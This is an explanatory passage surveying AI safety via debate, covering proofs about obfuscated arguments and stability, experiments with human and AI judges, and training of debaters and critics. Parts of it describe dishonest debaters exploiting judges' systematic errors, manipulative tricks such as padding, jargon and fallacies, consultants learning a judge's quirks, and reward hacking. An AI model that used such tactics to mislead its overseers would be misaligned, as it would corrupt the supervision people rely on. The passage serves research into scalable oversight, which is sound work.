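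Small errors in the stated probabilities can still add up over a long procedure. The theorem therefore assumes that if the probabilities of human answers shift by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K × δ, for some number K. The number of human judgements grows as K². If K is close to T, which can happen when the result depends on every step, debate does not reduce the judge's work.

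Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the number of judgements constant when K is constant, meaning that it doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the judge takes about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step under the rules as printed. Theorists rarely try to make such constants small, so a practical version would probably need far fewer samples, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

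### When the full argument is too long to write

These rules work only if Alice can write out an argument that people could check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a plainer account of the work, considers a model that has learned efficient rules of thumb from its training data. The model might answer a question in a few steps, but an argument for the answer that people could check might be about as long as the data.

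Alice can shorten her argument by explaining only the step that Bob disputes, but this can bring back the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose her own reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. If she writes out her own reasoning and then explains only the one step Bob picks, she writes just 2,000. But Bob can no longer check everything she relies on, because some of her steps may be claims that neither of them knows how to settle.

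The theorists considered letting Bob test whether Alice knows what she claims to know. If Alice says that a large number has no factors in certain ranges, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the result. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she bluffs. This works for factoring, but for some other problems, making up a question with a known answer is as hard as solving one. The theorists also could not find a useful definition of when two problems are similar enough for the test to be fair.

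### Giving probabilities instead of finding the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, still makes a claim and splits it into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to find fault with his estimates. The game goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which is larger the more Bob's estimate agrees with her.
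2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts. He can also say how they are connected, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. Bob's estimates for the parts imply a probability for the whole claim. If this differs from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses the same amount.
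5. Alice picks one part, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. In the last round, the human judge says whether the claim is true, and Alice gains or loses by comparing Bob's estimate with that answer.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and each round counts for more than the one before.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument. One step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob is sure that the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. He gives each step a 99 percent chance of being right and says that exactly one is wrong. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them.

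She now has to pick a step and dispute the 99 percent estimate. If she says it is too low, then 99 times out of 100 the judge finds the step correct and she gains 0.01. In the remaining case, the step is the wrong one and she loses 0.99. Her average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99, which is zero. She does no better by saying that the estimate is too high. When Bob had to find the mistake himself, she would have won 99 debates out of 100 with the same argument.

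Alice might have some idea of where the mistake is, in which case equal probabilities would be a poor choice for Bob. The theorem therefore gives Bob somewhat more computing power than Alice. For any strategy Alice settles on, Bob has a reply whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions they debate. The bound on his extra work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to split her 100 steps into a few groups, and then split the groups again.

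### The stability assumption

The same estimates cause trouble when Alice is honest. Suppose all 100 steps are correct and the conclusion is true, but Bob wants to deny it. He again gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each step 99 percent, and says that exactly one step is wrong. Alice knows that every step is correct, so she picks any of them and says that 99 percent is too low. She is right, but gains only 0.01, because Bob's estimate for any one step is nearly right even though his estimate for the conclusion is completely wrong.

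Bob doesn't have this opportunity when the conclusion depends on a vote among many pieces of evidence. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies of it are sound and favourable, and 60 out of 90 are. To deny that the drug works, Bob has to claim that at least 15 of those 60 are bad. If he doubts all 60 equally, he can give each at most a 75 percent chance of being good, so Alice gains 0.25 by having the judge examine any one of them.

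Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small errors about its parts can cause only small errors about its conclusion. More exactly, if Bob's probability for each part is off by at most ε, his probability for the conclusion is off by at most ρ × ε, where a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

| Argument | Parts that must fail to overturn it | Bob's highest estimate for each supporting part if he denies the conclusion | ρ |
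|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies are favourable | 15 | 75% | 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies are favourable | 1 | 98% | 50 |
| A proof with 100 steps | 1 | 99% | 100 |

The designers choose a limit for ρ in advance and set the rewards to match. With a limit of 4 and a single split, Alice earns 1/16 of a point if she is right and Bob admits it. Bob would lose 1/4 of a point by lying about the drug, so he does better to be honest. He would lose only 1/100 by lying about the proof, so there he does better to lie. Raising the limit to 100 would make honesty Bob's best policy for the proof as well, but it would shrink Alice's reward for a true answer to 1/10,000. Each further split would divide that reward by another 100, and rewards that small would be hard to learn from in training.

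An honest Alice may be unable to win with an unstable argument, but a dishonest Alice still can't benefit from one. The paper therefore treats stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. This improves on the earlier rules, under which a liar could win. However, some true answers earn no reward even though both debaters know they are true.

Alice can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding evidence. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work, points to John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts, which takes a majority vote at each stage. Voting works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Ten studies that reuse one faulty dataset would count as ten votes. The rules don't check for independence, so once Alice relies on voting, safety depends on it too.

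Mathematical proofs are the clearest kind of unstable argument, but computers can check many of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, and using debate only for claims that rest on many uncertain observations. The problem remains for long arguments in ordinary language in which every step matters, as in the physics puzzles. The researchers are still working out how common stable arguments are. The first version of their theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which they corrected in July 2026.

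### Barnes's doubts

Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that she was "really impressed" by the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title a bit misleading and said the rules did not solve the examples in her original account of the problem. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can build up, including every proof that needs all its steps.

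A judge could stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but this would also reject honest arguments with the same structure. Debate rules should therefore help the judge tell the two apart. A mathematician reading a long proof can often tell quickly whether a lemma is plausible, while nobody can tell at a glance which range of numbers contains a factor of a large number. Under good rules, the judge would accept a long argument if the debaters could have found any mistake it contained, and reject it if they couldn't.

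Irving agreed with her and said that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. He hoped for new experiments with people and with question sets designed to provoke it. Jacob Pfau, who was working with him, asked why the result shouldn't count for more, since it showed that obfuscation need not help liars. Pfau thought the practical value of debate would depend on how much training with it cost.

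Barnes's objection is right about what the theorem covers. The bad estimates in the 100-step example are identical whether the proof is sound or obfuscated, and a judge who sees only one step can hardly tell which it is. How much this matters depends on how often people need such arguments. Barnes allowed that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have won with several independent lines of evidence. She also mentioned a harder case, a model that learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. Such a model might translate a sentence correctly but have no compact argument that the translation is right.

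### How little the judge has to read

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how much of a debate a judge has to read if both debaters have unlimited computing power. Their judge reads 23 bits to settle a debate about a computation of a million logic gates. Twenty of those bits identify the gate that one debater disputes, and the other three give its inputs and output.

They proved that the judge can read equally few bits for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. The number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so making a question a thousand times longer adds only a handful of bits. They also proved that the judge can't manage with far fewer. Each bit the judge reads can send them to one of two places next, so 20 bits can lead to only about a million places. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must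 therefore be able to read at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose places at random reduces the number needed very little.

These numbers show that the judge's time need not limit debate. This doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, because Bob still has to know which gate is wrong. The paper lists debaters with limited computing power among its open problems.

### Picking a part at random

Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published simpler rules for the same stable arguments in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that the split is too sensitive, meaning its ρ is above the agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, and they debate it the same way until they reach a part that a person can judge.

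If Alice cites 60 of 90 studies to support a false claim that most of them favour the drug, at least 15 of the 60 must be bad. Bob can pick one of the 60 at random, without knowing anything about the studies, and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a bad one. In general his chance is at least 1/ρ. When some parts matter more than others, he can use a standard calculation to work out how often to pick each.

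Bob's chance of catching a lie shrinks with every further split. After three splits with ρ = 4, he catches it in at least one debate out of 64, so about 290 debates would give him a 99 percent chance of catching it. Checking everything would mean judging 729,000 parts (90 × 90 × 90). However, if Alice rests her case on 50 favourable studies out of 99, Bob points out that a single bad one would overturn it, and she loses even if she is right.

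Barnes and Christiano noticed in 2020 that random checks are enough when an argument fails only if many of its steps are wrong. Li and colleagues extended this to arguments with many levels. Their guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for each question separately instead of on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

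They also proved that no other rules can do much better on such arguments. With d splits, any method needs roughly ρᵈ human judgements to catch a lie reliably, counting those Bob predicts himself. This is why the 2023 rules, which need only one answer from a real person, make Bob check the entire argument. The proof assumes that one can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. A method that could read human judgement like a computer program would avoid the limit, but Li and colleagues think this implausible. They leave open whether Bob could do better by using what he knows about the subject, as Barnes's mathematician does with a lemma.

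Stability may even make the second debater unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. They designed rules for a single untrusted system, which work if the final answer stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. They consider this a natural condition, since an answer that one careless judgement can overturn is of little use. Their rules need the whole procedure to be specified in advance, whereas in debate Alice can make up her argument as she goes.

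### Training, unequal debaters and biased judges

All these theorems prove that certain strategies exist, but a developer needs training to find them. The proof for prover-estimator debate builds Bob's reply by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run this procedure, because it needs the answers that the debate is supposed to provide. The proof shows that a fairly small network could play well enough, but leaves open whether ordinary training would produce that network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against a strong reply. Li and colleagues expect their rules to be easier to train with, since a debater's best strategy doesn't depend on its opponent's, but they did not test this.

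A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if Alice knew where the mistake was and Bob didn't. Irving answered that Alice and Bob are supposed to be the same or similar models, and that Bob could also be shown Alice's thoughts. If Alice were much stronger, he expected her to find arguments that Bob couldn't answer.

Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges who are wrong in a predictable way, such as judges who treat every gloomy claim as improbable. Alice writes the parts and chooses among them, so she can lead the debate to a question that the judge will get wrong. Bob then loses points whether he contradicts the judge or his own earlier estimates. The 2023 theorem allows for people who answer inconsistently, but not for people who are reliably mistaken about certain questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human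 input and stability as separate assumptions.

Irving replied that debate is a shortcut for an enormous examination in which people would check every branch of an argument. If their biases would spoil the full examination, the shortcut is unreliable too, although some rules might withstand some kinds of bias. He singled out many organisations' plans to use such methods to supervise AI systems that do safety research. The judges would be assessing proposals for making AI safe, and "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

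## Tests of whether debates help a weaker judge

To find out whether judges are as easily misled as Irving feared, which proofs cannot show, researchers have staged debates about questions with known answers and counted how often the judge answered correctly. Most of the debaters were people or existing language models following instructions, not systems trained to win debates. The results therefore show how much a debate helps a judge, but not what debaters would learn if they were trained to win.

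### The adviser with no opponent

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without something to compare it with. One baseline is the judge's accuracy alone, but the usual one is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed. In many versions the judge can ask the adviser questions. Consultancy stands in for RLHF, where a person rates the work of one system that is trying to win approval. In both consultancy and debate, the judge gets help from somebody who knows more, so a difference in the judge's accuracy between the two should show what the opponent adds.

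In tests of consultancy, researchers have often assigned the adviser's answer at random, which makes it wrong half the time. Suppose a model would be right 90 percent of the time if it chose its own answer. A judge who always believed it would also be right 90 percent of the time, but only 50 percent under random assignment. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that random assignment can make consultancy artificially weak. They prefer open consultancy, where the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

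Random assignment is still a sensible way to test how a judge copes with a dishonest adviser, the case that matters most for safety, but it is a poor way to test whether debate improves on an adviser who is usually right. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a shorter account of the Elasky study, notes that some of the good results for debate came from experiments that used random assignment.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

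Several of the experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science-fiction stories. Anyone who reads the passage carefully can find the answer, but a judge who hasn't read it is in roughly the position of a layperson listening to experts.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested whether debate helps human judges in two experiments in 2022. People who knew a passage wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it, and other people judged which answer was right. Reading one round of arguments did not make the judges more accurate, and neither did adding a round of counter-arguments.

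In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the debates run longer and hid the story from the judge, who saw only the arguments and the quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Skilled human debaters argued both sides. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. They often got debates wrong because they ended them too early, sometimes right after changing their minds, so Michael and colleagues suggested making judges wait for at least one more round. The honest debaters also overlooked useful evidence in the story, so better debaters might have raised accuracy further.

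A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the experiment used the most persuasive one. Human judges got 161 of 953 decisions wrong. Their error rate was 12 percent in debates and 22 percent in consultancies. Weaker language models were 76 percent accurate when they judged the debates and 48 percent accurate when they had only the question. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as the 2018 proposal would predict if persuasion helps the honest side more.

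The mistakes in the two formats had different causes. In debates, most wrong verdicts happened because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In consultancies, they usually happened because the judge failed to get the key evidence from the adviser, and in 14 cases the judge accepted a wrong answer even though the adviser had given no plausible evidence for it.

There are two likely reasons why Parrish's judges gained nothing from debate and later judges benefited. Her debates were very short, and Elasky and colleagues group them with tests in which the judge could see the passage. If a story says that the captain stole the ring and the judge can't see the story, an honest debater only has to find and quote that sentence, while a dishonest debater has no such sentence to quote. Some of the benefit of debate in these experiments therefore seems to come from finding evidence rather than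 exposing bad reasoning. That would be useful when there is too much for a supervisor to read, but it would help less with a difficult proof, where the judge can see every line and still can't tell whether it is right.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports a similar result from an extension of the 2018 experiment, in which debaters revealed parts of an image. The original experiment compared debate only with showing random pixels, and the new one adds consultancy. When the judge was no longer learning, consultancy became less accurate as the agents became more capable, while debate stayed about as accurate. But debate was barely better than combining the judge's verdicts on many random selections from the image. When the judges continued to learn during the game, debate was about as effective as consultancy.

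### When the judge can see the whole problem

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024) used language models in every role and tried many more kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and logic. Debate did better than consultancy when the consultant was assigned an answer, although the gains were smaller than in the experiments with hidden stories. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

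To see why debates failed, Kenton and colleagues read 24 transcripts in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were logic problems. In 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Debate can therefore fail even when a debater finds the mistake, because the judge still has to recognise it. The other twelve transcripts came from TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods. In half of them the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had found a reading that suited its answer.

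Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions in which a second system does help. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. Another copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and argues for its view. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. Neither speaker has to defend something it believes is false. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

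They scored the judges by macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge who always gives the same verdict. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", the F1 score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of those verdicts that are right and R is the share of the solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts them all, accuracy is 80 percent. The F1 score is 0.89 for "correct" but zero for "incorrect", so macro-F1 is only 0.44.

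| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
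| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two it was no better, so the judge had nothing to gain from its critiques. The debaters could solve more of the problems than the judge in all five pairings, which shows that having more capable debaters is not enough to make debate help.

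The judge also has to check what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. Where debate helped, judges did this in at least 91 percent of the reviewed debates they decided correctly. The gpt-oss judge did it in 82 percent of consultancies but only 31 percent of debates. In debates, it tended to summarise what each speaker had said and pick one.

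When debate worked, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy, but rejected correct solutions about as often. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more valuable improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake, while failing to reward a right answer only wastes an example. Debate's extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, because on the programming problems a second independent adviser did not help judges as much as the critic did.

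Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were present together in three pairings and absent together in two, so these results don't show whether either would be enough alone. The pairings that benefited also contained the most capable models, and general ability might explain both.

When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's opening statement, the judges did just as well, and in the three successful pairings they gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. The whole benefit therefore came from a single critique. This is awkward for the theory of debate, because in the 2018 proofs each additional statement lets the same judge settle harder questions. These problems may not need a long exchange, since one failing test case is enough to refute a program. Rebuttals may also be more useful in training. Kenton,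 Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that an extra rebuttal during training partly made up for a weaker judge.

### People who start out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, on ten subjects such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and pictures of black holes. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then abandoned the idea as unworkable.

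Each participant chose a statement and gave a confidence level from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of at most 100 words, and chose again. About half the participants started with the wrong general idea, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The debaters knew more about the subject than most people but had no hidden text to quote from.

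The study analysed data from 507 people in five conditions. The main result comes from the 92 who read one debate and answered the same question before and after it. The number who answered correctly rose from 38 (41.3 percent) to 53 (57.6 percent), because 19 switched to the true statement and four switched to the false one. If debates were equally likely to push people either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.3 percent of the time. Correcting for the number of comparisons in the study raises this probability (the p-value) to 2.8 percent, still below the usual threshold of 5 percent.

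| Condition | Right before | Right after | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| Debate, measured before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
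| Debate, measured before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

The 80 people who heard from a single adviser did not become more accurate, since 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among people who read a debate. Supervisors who become more confident without becoming more accurate are a bad source of training data, and this result is some of the best evidence in the study for giving an adviser an opponent.

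These results have important limits. The adviser had an assigned answer, so this was the weaker form of consultancy. The two groups also started ten points apart, and the difference in their final accuracy (57.6 against 48.8 percent) is not statistically significant with groups of this size. The higher figure represents 53 correct answers out of 92, which is not clearly better than chance. Many people began with plausible but false beliefs, and the debates may have done more to correct these beliefs than to show people what was true.

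Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit may carry over to related questions. Accuracy in that condition was eight points higher after the debate, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Participants who reported high confidence were right more often. Among debate and discussion participants combined, 61.3 percent were right, compared with 74 percent of those who reported a confidence of at least 75.

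The researchers worked out these votes afterwards by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Giving more weight to confident people's votes produced the right answer in 47 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority. AISI has asked researchers whether weighting people's judgements by their confidence would improve alignment, and this result bears on that question, but a difference of two groups is little reason to prefer weighting. Most of the gain also seems to come from the debates themselves, since individuals from much the same sessions were right about 61 percent of the time.

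After people discussed the debate with each other for up to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. With two AI models in the discussion, it went from 54.3 to 57.1 percent. Neither change was significant, but confidence rose in both cases.

### The same debates before AI judges

The results are more mixed than the paper's title, which says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments. Without any special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading the debates, a statistically significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, just short of significance, and did no better with a single adviser. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell significantly, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Three other models from OpenAI and Google changed little.

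Most of these models already knew the answers, so debate could help them little. Carro and colleagues therefore instructed them to hold a true or a false general belief, to imitate the human participants. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved significantly, by 7 and 10 points. Claude Sonnet 4 did not, because debate pushed it further toward the belief it had been assigned. But it had been instructed both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so it may have been following one instruction at the expense of the other.

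Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate may work best when the debaters know somewhat more than the judge but not vastly more. Their results with human judges fit this explanation poorly, since the gap was presumably largest for people, who still benefited. Before relying on a particular pair of models, developers can at least measure whether it meets Elasky's condition that the critic must be better than the judge at spotting wrong answers.

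### Biased judges and juries

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that judges would believe whatever they wanted to believe. Carro's study partly addresses this worry. Among the 45 participants who began with a false general belief, 20 percent chose the right statement before the debate and 44 percent did afterwards. Debate seems to have weakened the belief's effect without removing it, since these participants were still wrong more often than right. The change is not statistically significant for this group alone.

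Judges can be biased by how they read arguments as well as by their beliefs, and a debater can exploit this. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories. Two language models argued over which of two suspects was guilty, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as adding length, using needless jargon, committing logical fallacies, or repeatedly returning to the first thing the judge had heard. That side was the truthful one in half of these debates.

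The tricks shifted verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right (p = 0.002). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was significant on its own. The researchers kept only debates in which a trick moved at least one of six AI models toward the side using it and none away from it, so ordinary verbosity or jargon may have a smaller effect. But training would also select the tricks that work. In a real debate both sides could use them, and nobody has shown whether the effects would cancel out.

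Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference could come from two stories having been easier than the others. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. Those who focused on physical evidence may have been better judges to begin with, but a study could easily test whether telling judges to look for such evidence helps.

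Majority votes, one of the remedies suggested in 2018, work well when judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of each other, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10 percent of the time, however many judges vote. In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models marked answers as right or wrong. The best jury of three scored 89.61 percent, barely above the best single judge's 89.55 percent, because the top models shared most of their errors.

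Carro's AI juries showed the same problem. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority during discussion, and they did so more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. Forcing a panel of three to agree lowered its accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, but because both varied together, it is unclear which helped.

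*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, 2026) names biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. A separate theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata argues that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and that juries with varied members might reduce this danger. Carro's results with AI panels give some support to the idea of varied juries, but that study used its human juries to test voting and discussion, not whether varied members do better than similar ones.

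An average error rate understates the danger, because debaters influence which questions the judge has to decide. If people misjudge one small question in a hundred, an examiner who picked questions at random would rarely be misled, but a debater who knew which ones people misjudge could aim for one in every debate. Irving therefore includes among the theory's requirements, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, that people do not make too many errors in unknown places.

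None of the experiments with human judges properly tested whether debaters would find and exploit a judge's weaknesses on their own. Carro's debaters argued for statements that the researchers had chosen, so they could not look for the ones that people were most likely to misjudge. Liu's debaters used tricks because they were instructed to. A debater trained to win would have a reason to find such weaknesses without being told.

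## Training language models by debate

Training also rewards a debater for telling the truth, if lies usually lose. The 2018 proposal depended on this, since people were meant to use the trained system's answers without holding a debate. Tests with untrained debaters can't show whether this works, because those debaters don't learn from losing. Their answers don't improve, and they don't discover new ways to fool the judge.

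*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a similar objection to the theory. The PSPACE theorem concerns what a judge could check, but somebody has to train the system first, and it is unclear how to teach a model something its supervisors cannot work out themselves. The paper therefore argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight.

### Debaters with assigned answers

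*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY passages that the judge could not see. Earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. A program checked which quotations really came from the passage. A debater earned more reward the more the judge preferred its answer, and the judge was trained at the same time on the correct answers.

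The debaters got better at winning, and the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. But stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so the gain seems to have come from training the judge. That training requires questions with known answers, and Radhakrishnan next wanted to find out whether a judge trained on such questions could supervise debates about a new kind of task.

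A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael improved a judge's accuracy by training the debaters themselves (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). They used a small open model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for the debaters and a fixed judge based on GPT-4 Turbo. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate transcripts. Training a lone consultant in the same way brought no such gain.

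The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training, while the trained consultants appeared to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. Arnesen and colleagues also tested both with a different judge, GPT-4o. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with the new one, but this was much less true of consultants. The consultants had probably learned to exploit quirks of the judge they trained with.

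However, the debaters' rebuttals did not seem to help the judge. With one consultant, the judge was right 68 percent of the time. Combining separate verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, raised this to 72 percent, and letting the judge read both together raised it to 75 percent. Debates in which each side could reply to the other reached 77 percent, and debates without replies did just as well.

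In both experiments the researchers assigned the answers, so half of the debaters had to defend a wrong one. The purpose of the 2018 proposal was to teach models to choose better answers, but training in these experiments could only make them argue better for the answers they were given.

### Critics for human labellers

OpenAI tested a simpler setup than full debate, in which an AI critic helps a human labeller and no opposing AI responds. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries by imitating human-written critiques. In one example, a summary says that a story is set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game. Labellers who saw the models' critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own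 answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. But the models also seemed able to detect flaws that they left out of their critiques, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written and then rated critiques of those programs, so they knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention. CriticGPT caught more of the hidden bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. For ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

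CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but also reported more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would be best for training. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone but reported fewer false ones.

The improved labels were meant to help train better models, but McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on them because the comparison would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would help, and warned that critics might add their own consistent biases to the labels. A model trained on those labels could then learn to exploit the critic's mistakes.

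### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported what happens when a model trains against a critic that is learning at the same time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Each debate had three steps:

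1. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, reasons in private and then writes a solution.
2. Bob, the same network with a different prompt, reads the solution and criticises it.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct.

The judge gives eight separate verdicts. If six favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Training adjusts the shared network to do better in both roles, but the judge stays frozen. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the test problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

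The researchers compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which there is no Bob and the judge sees only Alice's solution. They also trained Alice on verifiable rewards, checking her final answer against the known one, to get a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve. In the other runs, they used the known answers only to measure results.

No people take part in this game. The DeepMind team writes in its post about the work, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that it expects each generation of AI models to supply rewards for the next, because people cannot read attempts at a task that run to millions of tokens. People would instead design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

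### Measuring how far the judge has been fooled

A rising reward can mean that Alice is solving more problems or that she is getting better at persuading the judge. To tell these apart, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the known answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

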